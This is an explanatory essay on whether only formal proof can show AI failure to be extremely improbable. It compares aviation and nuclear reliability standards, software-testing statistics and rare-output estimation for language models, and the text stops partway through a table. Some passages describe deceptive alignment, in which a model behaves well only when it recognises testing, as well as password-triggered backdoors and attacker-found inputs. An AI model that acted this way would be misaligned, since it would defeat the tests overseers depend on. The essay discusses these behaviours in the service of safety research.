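# Is Mathematical Proof the Only Way to Show That AI Failure Is Extremely Improbable?

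## Extremely improbable failure and the claim that only proof can show it

Regulators of airliners and nuclear power plants require designers to show, before a machine enters service, that its worst failures will almost never happen. In commercial aviation, the limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, too long to establish the figure by flying an aircraft, so engineers have to argue for it. Some AI researchers think advanced AI systems will need a similar standard, and some of them think only a mathematical proof could show that a system meets it. They have in mind formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a program or circuit obeys a precisely written rule in every case the proof's assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to test.

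### The numbers that regulators ask for

The aviation figure appears in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the systems of large airliners. The guidance is not legally binding. It describes one accepted way to comply with section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards, which requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from any single failure. A failure condition is a state caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. The FAA grades these conditions by the harm they would do.

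| Severity | Typical effect | Term for the allowed probability | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
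| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

The last column is an average over a whole fleet. Analysts predict how many times the condition will occur across the operating lives of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. A condition exactly at the one-in-a-billion limit then has about a 9% chance of occurring at least once. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to see in the total life of all aircraft of the type.

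According to the FAA, the figure dates from the 1960s, when the British officials who certified Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one per ten million hours for all such hazards together. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the limit, or one per billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. It does not treat the numbers as goals or expectations for accident rates, and it has kept them because aircraft designed under them and the rest of its guidance have been acceptably safe in service.

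Engineers reach a number that small mostly by multiplying. If one control channel fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that tests and service records can establish, and a second, independent channel fails equally often, then both fail within the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Nobody has observed that combined rate. It follows from the two observable rates and the assumption that no single cause, such as a fire, the loss of a shared power supply, or a design mistake common to both, disables both channels. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and the FAA is strict about it. Designers must count a set of failures as a single failure unless they can show that the failures are independent, and they must assume that single failures will happen, however unlikely. The FAA also warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a condition is extremely improbable,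 because the analysis is uncertain, and it wants engineering judgement as well.

The probability calculations mostly leave out two large sources of accidents. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on the errors of crews and maintenance staff, so analysts check that a task is reasonable and then assume that people do it correctly. For mistakes in the requirements, design and software of complex systems, the FAA relies on "development assurance", a planned programme of reviews and checks that is more rigorous when a malfunction could do more harm. The faults that worry AI researchers are mainly of this second kind. A trained neural network does the wrong thing because of how people built and trained it, not because it wears out like a pump, and bench tests cannot measure the failure rate of a design decision.

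Nuclear analysts measure risk per reactor per year. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents that seriously damage the fuel, and large release frequency covers the rarer accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material also escapes. The choice of unit affects how small a risk seems. A hypothetical core damage frequency of one in 100,000 reactor-years is about one in a billion per hour for a single reactor running around the clock, which looks similar to the aviation figure. Across 400 such reactors, it means one damaged core every 250 years on average. These frequencies, too, come from models of how pumps, valves, power supplies and operators could fail in combination, not from counts of past accidents.

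The nuclear field uses a second idea for the worst accidents, one that does not reduce to a frequency. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024) gives designers of new plants recommendations on the "practical elimination" of any sequence of events that could lead to an early or a large radioactive release. Engineers usually take the term to mean that either the sequence is physically impossible or designers can say with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. Confidence matters as much as low probability, because a calculation may yield one in a billion and still deserve little trust if the chance that somebody left a failure out of the model is one in a thousand.

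### A lift, a model and a proof

Suppose a lift must never move with its doors open. To prove that it never does, an engineer needs a description of the lift, a statement of the rule and a method of checking the description against the rule. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call these the world model, the safety specification and the verifier.

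The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Here the system is the lift's controller, whose four possible outputs are commands to open the doors, close them, start the motor and stop it. In the model, the lift is either moving or still, its doors are either open or closed, and each command changes exactly one of those facts. The safety specification, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, is that the lift never moves with its doors open. The controller opens the doors only when the lift is still, and starts the motor only when the doors are closed.

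The verifier is whatever procedure establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For this lift, it can try every possibility. The lift starts still, with its doors closed, and the controller can either open the doors or start the motor. If it opens the doors, it can then only close them again. If it starts the motor, it can then only stop it. The lift can therefore reach three of the four combinations, but no sequence of commands, however long, leads to the forbidden fourth. The proof covers anything the passengers might do, because the model allows any button to be pressed at any moment and assigns no probabilities to their choices. Computer scientists call this treatment nondeterminism. The list of three combinations, with a note of where each command leads, serves as a proof certificate, a record that a small, trusted program can check mechanically, so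 nobody has to trust the engineer who produced it.

No amount of riding the lift up and down would have established this. But the proof is about a model of the lift. If the real controller learns about the doors from a switch, and the switch sticks in the "closed" position, the controller can start the motor with the doors open. The proof is still valid, but the model is wrong. Any difference between the model and the real lift that matters to the specification is a model error. The specification can also be inadequate. If the closed doors have trapped someone's scarf, the lift can injure that person by moving, even though it meets the specification.

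The engineer can repair the model by admitting that switches stick, and can fit a second switch so that the motor starts only if both read "closed". The engineer can no longer prove that the lift never moves with open doors, but can prove an upper limit on how often it does. If each switch sticks with a probability of at most one in 100,000 per journey, and the two stick independently, then the lift moves with open doors on at most one journey in ten billion. This limit is a sound bound, which means that the true probability never exceeds it as long as the world model is right. Like the aviation calculation, it depends on a measured failure rate and a claim of independence. The proof ensures that the reasoning from these premises to the conclusion leaves no case out, but it does not establish the premises themselves.

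### Who says "only", and how firmly

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) word the claim most boldly in *Provably Safe Systems*. They want every powerful AI system to carry a machine-checkable proof that it obeys rules set by people. In the abstract, they call this approach "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI that can do most cognitive work as well as a human. Later, they say more cautiously that it is "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk and "may be" the only guaranteed solution to the problem of control.

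These wordings differ in meaning as well as confidence. If "guarantee" means a mathematical proof, the claim that only proof gives a guarantee is close to a truism. The claim that no other approach would avoid disaster is a prediction about the world, and it is far stronger because a system could be safe without anyone having proved it so. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish a world with AGI that turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good grounds for believing that it is safe, and they want the second.

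Tegmark and Omohundro start from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every mathematical structure that satisfies certain axioms can be proved from those axioms. So a safety property that can't be proved from the axioms must fail in at least one such structure. They add that real computers have only finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find and a malicious one would exploit.

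The inference holds for a completely specified program on hardware that behaves exactly as described. It is less secure for a program together with its surroundings, because the structure in which the property fails need only be one that the axioms permit, and it may not be the actual world. Suppose the lift has a mechanical interlock that cuts the motor whenever the doors open, but the engineer forgets to include it in the model. A proof that relies on the interlock will fail, even though the lift is safe. The lack of a proof may therefore result from a flaw in the machine or only from a gap in its description. In practice, a proof may also exist that nobody has found yet.

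The next step of the argument, which does not depend on Gödel, is that without an explicit proof of safety, people must rely on beliefs and evidence, and a clever adversary can manipulate both. A proof is harder to manipulate because a false theorem has no valid proof, however intelligent the author, and because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes only about 300 lines of Python. People would have to trust only that code and the hardware running it, so they could let an untrusted AI write both the program and its proof. This is an advantage over tests, which a system might recognise and behave well for. But the advantage does not extend to the measurements behind the world model. Somebody had to measure how often the lift's switches stick, and an adversary that can tamper with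 test results can tamper with those measurements too. Tegmark and Omohundro list part of this difficulty among their open problems, because any mathematical description of a physical device is an approximation and someone has to put limits on its error.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (December 2023) set the standard that the laws of physics should make harm impossible. His example of progress was much more modest. He and a colleague, Ziming Liu, trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into a short Python program, and then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Testing could not have shown this for all numbers. However, addition has a specification that everyone accepts and no surroundings to model, so it avoids the two difficulties that arose with the lift. Tegmark's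 policy proposal was also less strict than his standard. He proposed to outlaw AGI that lacks provable safety bounds, or "at least" quantitative ones, and a quantitative bound might in principle rest on something other than proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which uses "necessary" where the two had earlier used "only". In the abstract, Dalrymple and colleagues set out to argue that their approach, guaranteed safe AI, is necessary. The term covers a family of methods that use a world model, a specification and a verifier to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. In the conclusion, they write that the approach "may be necessary" and belongs in a portfolio with testing and other methods. They also allow that it "may not be the only route" to such guarantees. The other route they describe is to extract a readable version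 of a trained system's decision rules and prove safety properties of those rules directly. This would not need a separate world model, but it would still depend on proof, so it does not weaken the claim that only proof will do.

David Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead authors, directs a similar research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), he says that current techniques cannot be relied on in isolation, and that he and his colleagues believe world models combined with proofs can give AI "the same kind of safety assurances" that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. He does not say that only proof can provide them. The comparison with passenger aviation is also awkward, because its assurances came from redundancy, conservative design, rules against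 single failures and a great many flight hours, rather than from proofs that whole aircraft were safe.

The most cautious version of the claim has the widest support. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities from an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It says that techniques for quantitative safety, including formal verification, "could" provide assurances like those that industry already has for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but says that current models and methods do not permit strong assurance about how frontier systems, the most capable AI of the day, will behave. Proponents were involved in this assessment. Tegmark sat on the planning committee with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both signed the 2024 position paper.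 Proponents and critics disagree largely about what further research could deliver.

All these wordings contain two separate claims. One is that only proof can support a figure such as one in a billion. Aviation practice contradicts this claim if it is taken without qualification. For simple, conventional equipment, the FAA will accept engineering judgement, built-in redundancy and a good service record as evidence that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, sometimes without any calculation. But that evidence is convincing because the equipment closely resembles equipment that has already flown on many aircraft in similar conditions, and a novel AI system has no such predecessor. The claim therefore has to be judged for systems without a long and relevant record, where it is much harder to dismiss.

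The other claim is that proof can support such a figure. The lift example suggests that it can when the surroundings are simple enough to describe completely, the specification captures what people mean by "safe", and the failure rates used in the model are well founded. These conditions get harder to meet as a system's surroundings become more open. For an advanced AI system, it may be that neither proof nor tests and service records can establish a figure of one in a billion. Nobody could then honestly certify the system to that figure, and a regulator would have to keep it out of service or accept a weaker standard.

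## Flight software and language models: what testing and statistics can show

The obvious alternative to proof is to run a system for a long time and count its failures. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, a system with a failure rate above about 3/T would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. Statisticians therefore call 3/T the 95% upper limit on the rate for a system that has run T hours without failing. To bring that limit down to one in a billion per hour, the aviation regulators' figure for a catastrophic failure, engineers need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take some 340,000 years for a single unit running day and night, or 340 years for a thousand units running side by side. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about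 4.7 billion hours.

### Two papers from 1993

Software is an unusual subject for this kind of statistics because it doesn't wear out. A program either contains a fault or it doesn't. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, instead treated the program's inputs as random, since they arrive unpredictably from the outside world and occasionally expose a fault. They assumed that every input has the same small probability of exposing one. If that probability varied during a flight, testing would be harder because testers would have to measure it separately for each stage.

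Their worked example is a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than once in a billion hours. One such unit would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten units running at once, the first failure would take 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 it would take 114 years, but fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten. If a program receives only one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time for one unit falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control system takes ten or more inputs every second, so this doesn't help aircraft designers.

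Extrapolating from the debugging record does not make the testing time practical. This method fits a curve to the failure rates measured as bugs are removed, then uses it to predict later rates. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates also assume that a curve fitted to frequent failures holds for extremely rare ones, which nobody could check.

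Hardware engineers get very low failure rates from redundancy by multiplying the rates of separate channels, as in the earlier example of two control channels. The same calculation works for software only if separately written versions fail independently. In one such design, three teams each write a version of a program, and the system acts on the majority vote. If each version fails independently on one execution in a million, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the same three versions could fail together as often as once in 100 hours. Programmers who work separately still make mistakes on the same hard cases. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident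 errors than independence would allow.

Even a more careful experiment could not show that versions fail independently at the rates that matter, though it could show that they fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An analyst who concluded from this that the versions were independent would understate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

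Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same limit using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer updates an initial degree of belief on the evidence. They also assumed a constant failure rate and tests that match real use. If the observer begins with no opinion about the rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of surviving 1,000 more, and about one chance in a thousand of surviving a million more. An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must have more or less expected them from the start.

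Such a belief could come from a good record with earlier products, but that record adds little support. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again began with no opinion, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the eleventh product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short, even on the generous assumption that it resembles the first ten.

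Littlewood and Strigini do not think that proof can show failure to be extremely improbable either. People and software tools make mistakes in proofs, and a mistaken proof is no evidence of how often the program fails. More fundamentally, a modelling error remains possible however good the proof is. They thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they judged that proofs did not yet do so for any problem.

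NASA drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. On a web page that Butler curated, it argued that because nobody can measure a failure rate as low as one in a billion, engineers have "no choice" but to build life-critical systems by the most rigorous means they have, namely formal methods. This argument resembles the later claim that only proof will do, but it concerns how to build a system and does not show that a system built that way would achieve that failure rate. Butler and Finelli wrote that, for systems this reliable, the choice between formal verification and redundant software has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

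### How aviation certifies software without a number

Airliners have depended on software for decades. Regulators accept it on a different basis, development assurance, which is the planned reviews and checks that the FAA relies on to address design mistakes. RTCA, a US standards organisation for aviation, publishes the guidelines for airborne software, known as DO-178, which sort software into levels by the harm that a malfunction could do. Level A covers software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, and level E covers software with no effect on safety. At the higher levels, people who did not write the code must do more of the checking.

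No level comes with a failure probability for the code itself. Littlewood and Strigini quote the explanation in the 1985 edition, which also appeared in a 1992 draft of the next one. The drafters had hoped to set numerical requirements, so they looked for ways to estimate the probability of errors remaining after verification. They concluded that the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" and therefore set no such requirements. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, is slightly more favourable to statistics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

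Littlewood and Strigini criticized the aviation approach. As they read it, regulators still need a very low failure probability but, because nobody can demonstrate one, they certify software by an inadequate method. They argued that if the figure of one in a billion came from a real analysis of risk, it would have to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, view the practice more favorably. They suggest that reviews and tests under DO-178 are best understood as evidence that a program has no critical faults at all. Such a program never fails critically, however long it runs, so on this reading assessors need to estimate the chance that a critical fault remains, rather than a tiny failure rate.

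Littlewood and Rushby think the service record supports the practice. They knew of no critical failure in Airbus flight control systems, which use two or more different versions of the software, despite enormous numbers of flight hours. An Airbus A330 did have an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008 because of a poor algorithm for filtering false spikes out of a sensor's readings, but that software had no diverse backup. Even a perfect record would take a long time to support the regulators' number. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to accumulate three billion hours, and the software would have to stay the same throughout. A good record can also end abruptly, as it did for the Bell telephone switches in the US, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

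Nobody in aviation claims to have shown a figure of one in a billion for the code, so aviation doesn't refute the claim that only proof can support that figure for complex software. This also makes the comparison between AI and passenger aviation even more awkward. Aviation practice does show that regulators can have good reasons to allow a system into service without such a number, but those reasons don't apply well to neural networks. Inspectors of flight software can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and check whether they do so correctly. A trained network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights, so inspectors can't trace a requirement to a few of them.

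### One channel that is tested and one that is simple

Littlewood and Strigini suggested another approach, designing systems so that no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. They noted that UK nuclear guidelines did not let analysts assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, where a demand is an occasion when a safety system has to act. The rest of the safety has to come from separate equipment. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler similarly consider formal verification tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it.

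Littlewood and Rushby show how much a suitable design can help. Their example is the protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, far too many for anyone to claim that they contain no faults. Its probability of failure was required to be at most one in 1,000 per demand. The secondary channel is hard-wired and so much simpler that someone could plausibly claim its design has no faults.

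The system fails only if the complicated channel, A, and the simple one, B, both fail on the same demand. Ordinarily, an analyst can't multiply their failure probabilities, because a demand on which A fails is probably a hard one, so B is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether B is "perfect", meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it runs. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, they make the worst-case assumption that it fails whenever A does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

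These two events can be multiplied. B's perfection is a permanent fact about B and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once analysts know how often A fails and how likely B was to turn out imperfect, A's failure on a particular demand gives them no further information about B. Hence

probability of system failure ≤ (probability that A fails on a demand) × (probability that B is imperfect).

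If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in ten million. To support the figure for A with 95% confidence, engineers need about 30,000 randomly chosen demands without a failure. Testing the whole system directly would take 30 million. Littlewood and Rushby consider one failure in 10,000 demands to be about the lowest rate that statistical testing can credibly support.

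The argument depends on several conditions. Testers have to choose the demands for A with the same probabilities as in real operation, and they need a reliable way to tell right responses from wrong ones. B has to stay simple, and a single fault found in its final checks would invalidate the claim of perfection, so engineers would have to replace the whole channel. The two channels must share as little equipment as possible. They also rely on the same understanding of what counts as dangerous, so both may fail together if it is wrong.

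Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for such shared causes. They suggest a cautious value of one in 100,000, partly because UK nuclear guidance recommends going no lower. Adding this to the example above raises the limit from one in ten million to about one in 100,000. Their own example, with one in 1,000 for A and one in 100 for B, comes to about two in 100,000, and half of that is the allowance for shared causes. They say that one reasonable response to common-cause failure is to distrust claims of ultra-high reliability in general.

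Littlewood and Povyakalo proposed another way to do the calculation, in which assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below one in 10,000, can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. That still leaves as much as 15% doubt. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the two-channel approach to cases where the second channel is only "quasi-perfect".

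The probability that B is imperfect is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Littlewood and Rushby regard values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 as credible for a simple and thoroughly verified channel, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such values. An assessor with no other evidence would need about 1,000 similar programs, all free of faults, to justify one in 1,000 by the formula for a development method's track record, (n + 1)/(n + 2). Formal proof is by far the best substitute for such a record, but the assessor still has to estimate by judgement the chance of an error in the specification or the tools.

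Unlike a reactor, an aeroplane in flight can't be made safe by shutting it down. Aircraft designers can instead use a simple monitor to watch the complicated system and raise an alarm when something seems wrong, and Littlewood and Rushby extend their bound to this arrangement. But a monitor can do harm by raising an alarm at the wrong moment. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor classified those readings as impossible, attributed them to a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. The monitor worked as designed, so a proof of its code would not have revealed the problem.

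The two-channel argument is a partial counterexample to the claim that only proof will do. An analyst can use it to support a failure probability of one in ten million, and perhaps lower, with most of the evidence for the complicated channel coming from testing. But it works only if the second channel is so simple that a proof, or something close to one, is feasible.

### Why AI is harder to test

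Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If failures are counted per request instead of per hour, three billion responses without a failure would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at one per billion requests. Such a test would be expensive but possible. However, a person or program would have to judge all three billion responses, and a judge that misses one bad answer in a thousand could miss the failures that matter. Even a rate of one failure per billion requests would mean about one failure a day for a model that handles a billion requests a day.

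A greater difficulty is that a test result holds only for inputs like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software, whose reliability differs from one user to the next, and nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. People put language models to new uses all the time, and some look for inputs that make a model misbehave. An input that testers would meet once in a trillion requests may become common within hours of someone publishing it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center in California, gives this as a main reason for its research. It also raises the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a model uses clues to distinguish training from deployment and behaves well only in training. Three billion clean test responses from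 such a model would not show that it behaves well in deployment.

These difficulties also affect the two-channel argument. If a language model is channel A, an attacker who can reliably make it fail pushes its failure probability towards one, whatever the tests found, and only channel B is left to provide protection. With the numbers above, the figure rises from one in ten million to one in 1,000, which is the probability that B has a fault, and the attacker can then look for one.

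### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Researchers have nevertheless tried to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Wu and Hilton did this with three small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, in a setting where they could check their estimates. The models had one, two and four layers. A language model gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The rare event was one particular token getting the highest score. The inputs were strings of random tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish text or fragments of Python code ending in a colon.

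For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to estimate the true probabilities, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, so that simple counting would nearly always give zero. The estimates of the true probabilities are themselves rough at the bottom of the range, where 4.3 billion runs produce about four occurrences of a token.

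Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and then corrects for the difference. If an input is 10,000 times as likely in the new distribution as in the original, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth. One method raises the probability of individual tokens that tend to increase the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together. Neither method assumes a particular shape for the tail of the distribution, where the rare and extreme cases lie, but both assume that the search will find the inputs responsible for most of the event's probability. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but if a search misses an important group of inputs, its estimate will be too low and nothing in the result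 will show the error.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, so they can estimate the probability of an event that never occurs in the sample. The simpler one records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score, fits a bell curve to those shortfalls and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the shortfall is zero. It assumes that the shortfalls still follow the bell curve in the tail. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's final internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts are independent even in extreme cases, which a lack of correlation on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee.

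Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An exact estimate scores zero, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. This asymmetry suits safety work, where underestimates are more dangerous. Both forms of importance sampling did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token. The random walk did best on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them.

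The comparison was easier for the methods than real use would be. Many of the raw estimates were zero, where the formula is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. A developer worried about a real catastrophe would not have these true probabilities. Wu and Hilton also point out that all their inputs consisted of independent random tokens and all their events were single tokens, whereas the behaviour people fear involves long outputs or actions in the world.

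Wu and Hilton describe one case in which importance sampling is hopeless. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible. Anyone can still estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random. This is why they remain interested in extrapolation despite its poorer scores. But a similar example counts against extrapolation, because if someone had built a model to misbehave on one secret password, its internal activity on ordinary inputs might not reveal this.

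*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies behaviours that worry developers, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. A model can respond differently each time it gets the same query, so each query has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most queries, and the danger comes from the few with the highest values. The researchers found that the highest value in a sample grows predictably as the sample gets larger, and used this pattern to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

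Their method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the sample and that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. They could check the forecast against what happened for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. At that ratio, a forecast for a billion queries would still need about a million test queries. A developer who started from a thousand would be relying on a part of the tail that nobody had examined, much as Butler and Finelli's debugging curves did.

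Several papers from 2026 address parts of the same problem. One of them, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applies importance sampling to the outputs for one fixed query. The researchers alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, which would take tens of thousands of samples by simple counting. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but the altered version must be harmful in the same ways as the original. If the original is also harmful in a way that the altered version rarely is, the estimate will usually be too low.

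*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same task and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton. Its method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one input in ten reaches a certain score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on, then nine steps lead to an event with a probability of one in a billion. Each step is common enough to measure. This works only if inputs can get gradually closer to producing the bad output, which they can't if a password switches the behaviour on all at once.

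*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method, RARETRAP, for outsiders who cannot see a model's internal activity. It takes values of a variable with a bell-curve distribution and uses a second language model to turn each value into a prompt. The resulting probability therefore applies to prompts generated this way, and someone would have to show separately that real users' prompts resemble them. The paper also notes that a simulation OpenAI uses to estimate how often its models misbehave in deployment loses resolution when an event is rare enough.

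All of these methods produce estimates rather than sound bounds. The estimates are useful for comparing two versions of a model or deciding which fault to fix first. Underestimating the risk matters much more when a regulator has to rule out a catastrophe, and these methods provide little indication that an estimate is too low.

Wu and Hilton suggest how an estimator might one day deal with attackers and with models that recognise tests. Researchers would define a distribution wide enough to give every input that could occur in deployment some probability, then estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour under that distribution. They would have to estimate probabilities far smaller than any in Wu and Hilton's experiments. The models in those experiments have a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens, so if all strings of 20 tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of about one in 10^94.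 An attacker needs only one string that works. No one could check an estimate that small by counting failures, but a proof that no input produces the behaviour would cover every string, including the attacker's.

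## The guaranteed safe AI proposal of 2024

A proof that no input can make a model produce a certain output would hold against any attacker. But people usually worry about an output because of what it leads to. For example, an engineer who examines only the program of an automatic insulin pump can prove that it never delivers more than five units of insulin in an hour. The patient wants to know that their blood sugar will never fall dangerously low, but that also depends on their weight, their last meal and whether they have just exercised, so a dose that suits one patient could kill another.

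The limit of five units is an input-output property, a rule about which outputs the program may produce for which inputs. The engineer can check it without knowing anything about patients. The rule about blood sugar concerns an outcome in the world, and nobody can prove that the program meets it without a mathematical description of what insulin does to a body. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want guarantees about outcomes, so guaranteed safe AI includes a description of this kind, called a world model.

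### Three criteria and three ladders

Definition 3.1 of their 2024 position paper sets three criteria for a guaranteed safe approach, one for each component of the lift example: a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The verifier must provide a quantitative assurance that can be audited. Developers may use several specifications or world models, or a probability distribution over them, because people can be unsure what counts as harm and how the world works.

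A specification can be much simpler than a reward function, which scores outcomes so that a system can pursue the best ones. It may just forbid certain actions, such as copying the system to outside computers or changing its source code. For the pump, it might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in a million per year. Agustín Martínez Suñé argued that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can include a probability of harm. This was a reply to one of the critics who took the approach to promise zero failures.

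The world model only has to describe what matters to the specification in the system's intended use. It can be separate from any model the AI system uses to make its own plans. Engineers could therefore verify a neural network without understanding how it works inside. In principle, the proof would cover a network with hidden aims as well as an honest one, if the world model includes everything the network can do.

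Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if someone could build them. They rank world models from 0 to 5, where 5 would provide the most safety.

| Rung | World model | What this could mean for the insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model | Engineers train the pump on patient records and leave their assumptions unstated |
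| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | A neural network predicts blood sugar |
| 2 | A trained system that generates causal models, which people test against models they already trust | A network proposes equations for blood sugar, and researchers check that it gives enough weight to published ones |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities that experts can audit in full | Diabetes specialists read and check every equation |
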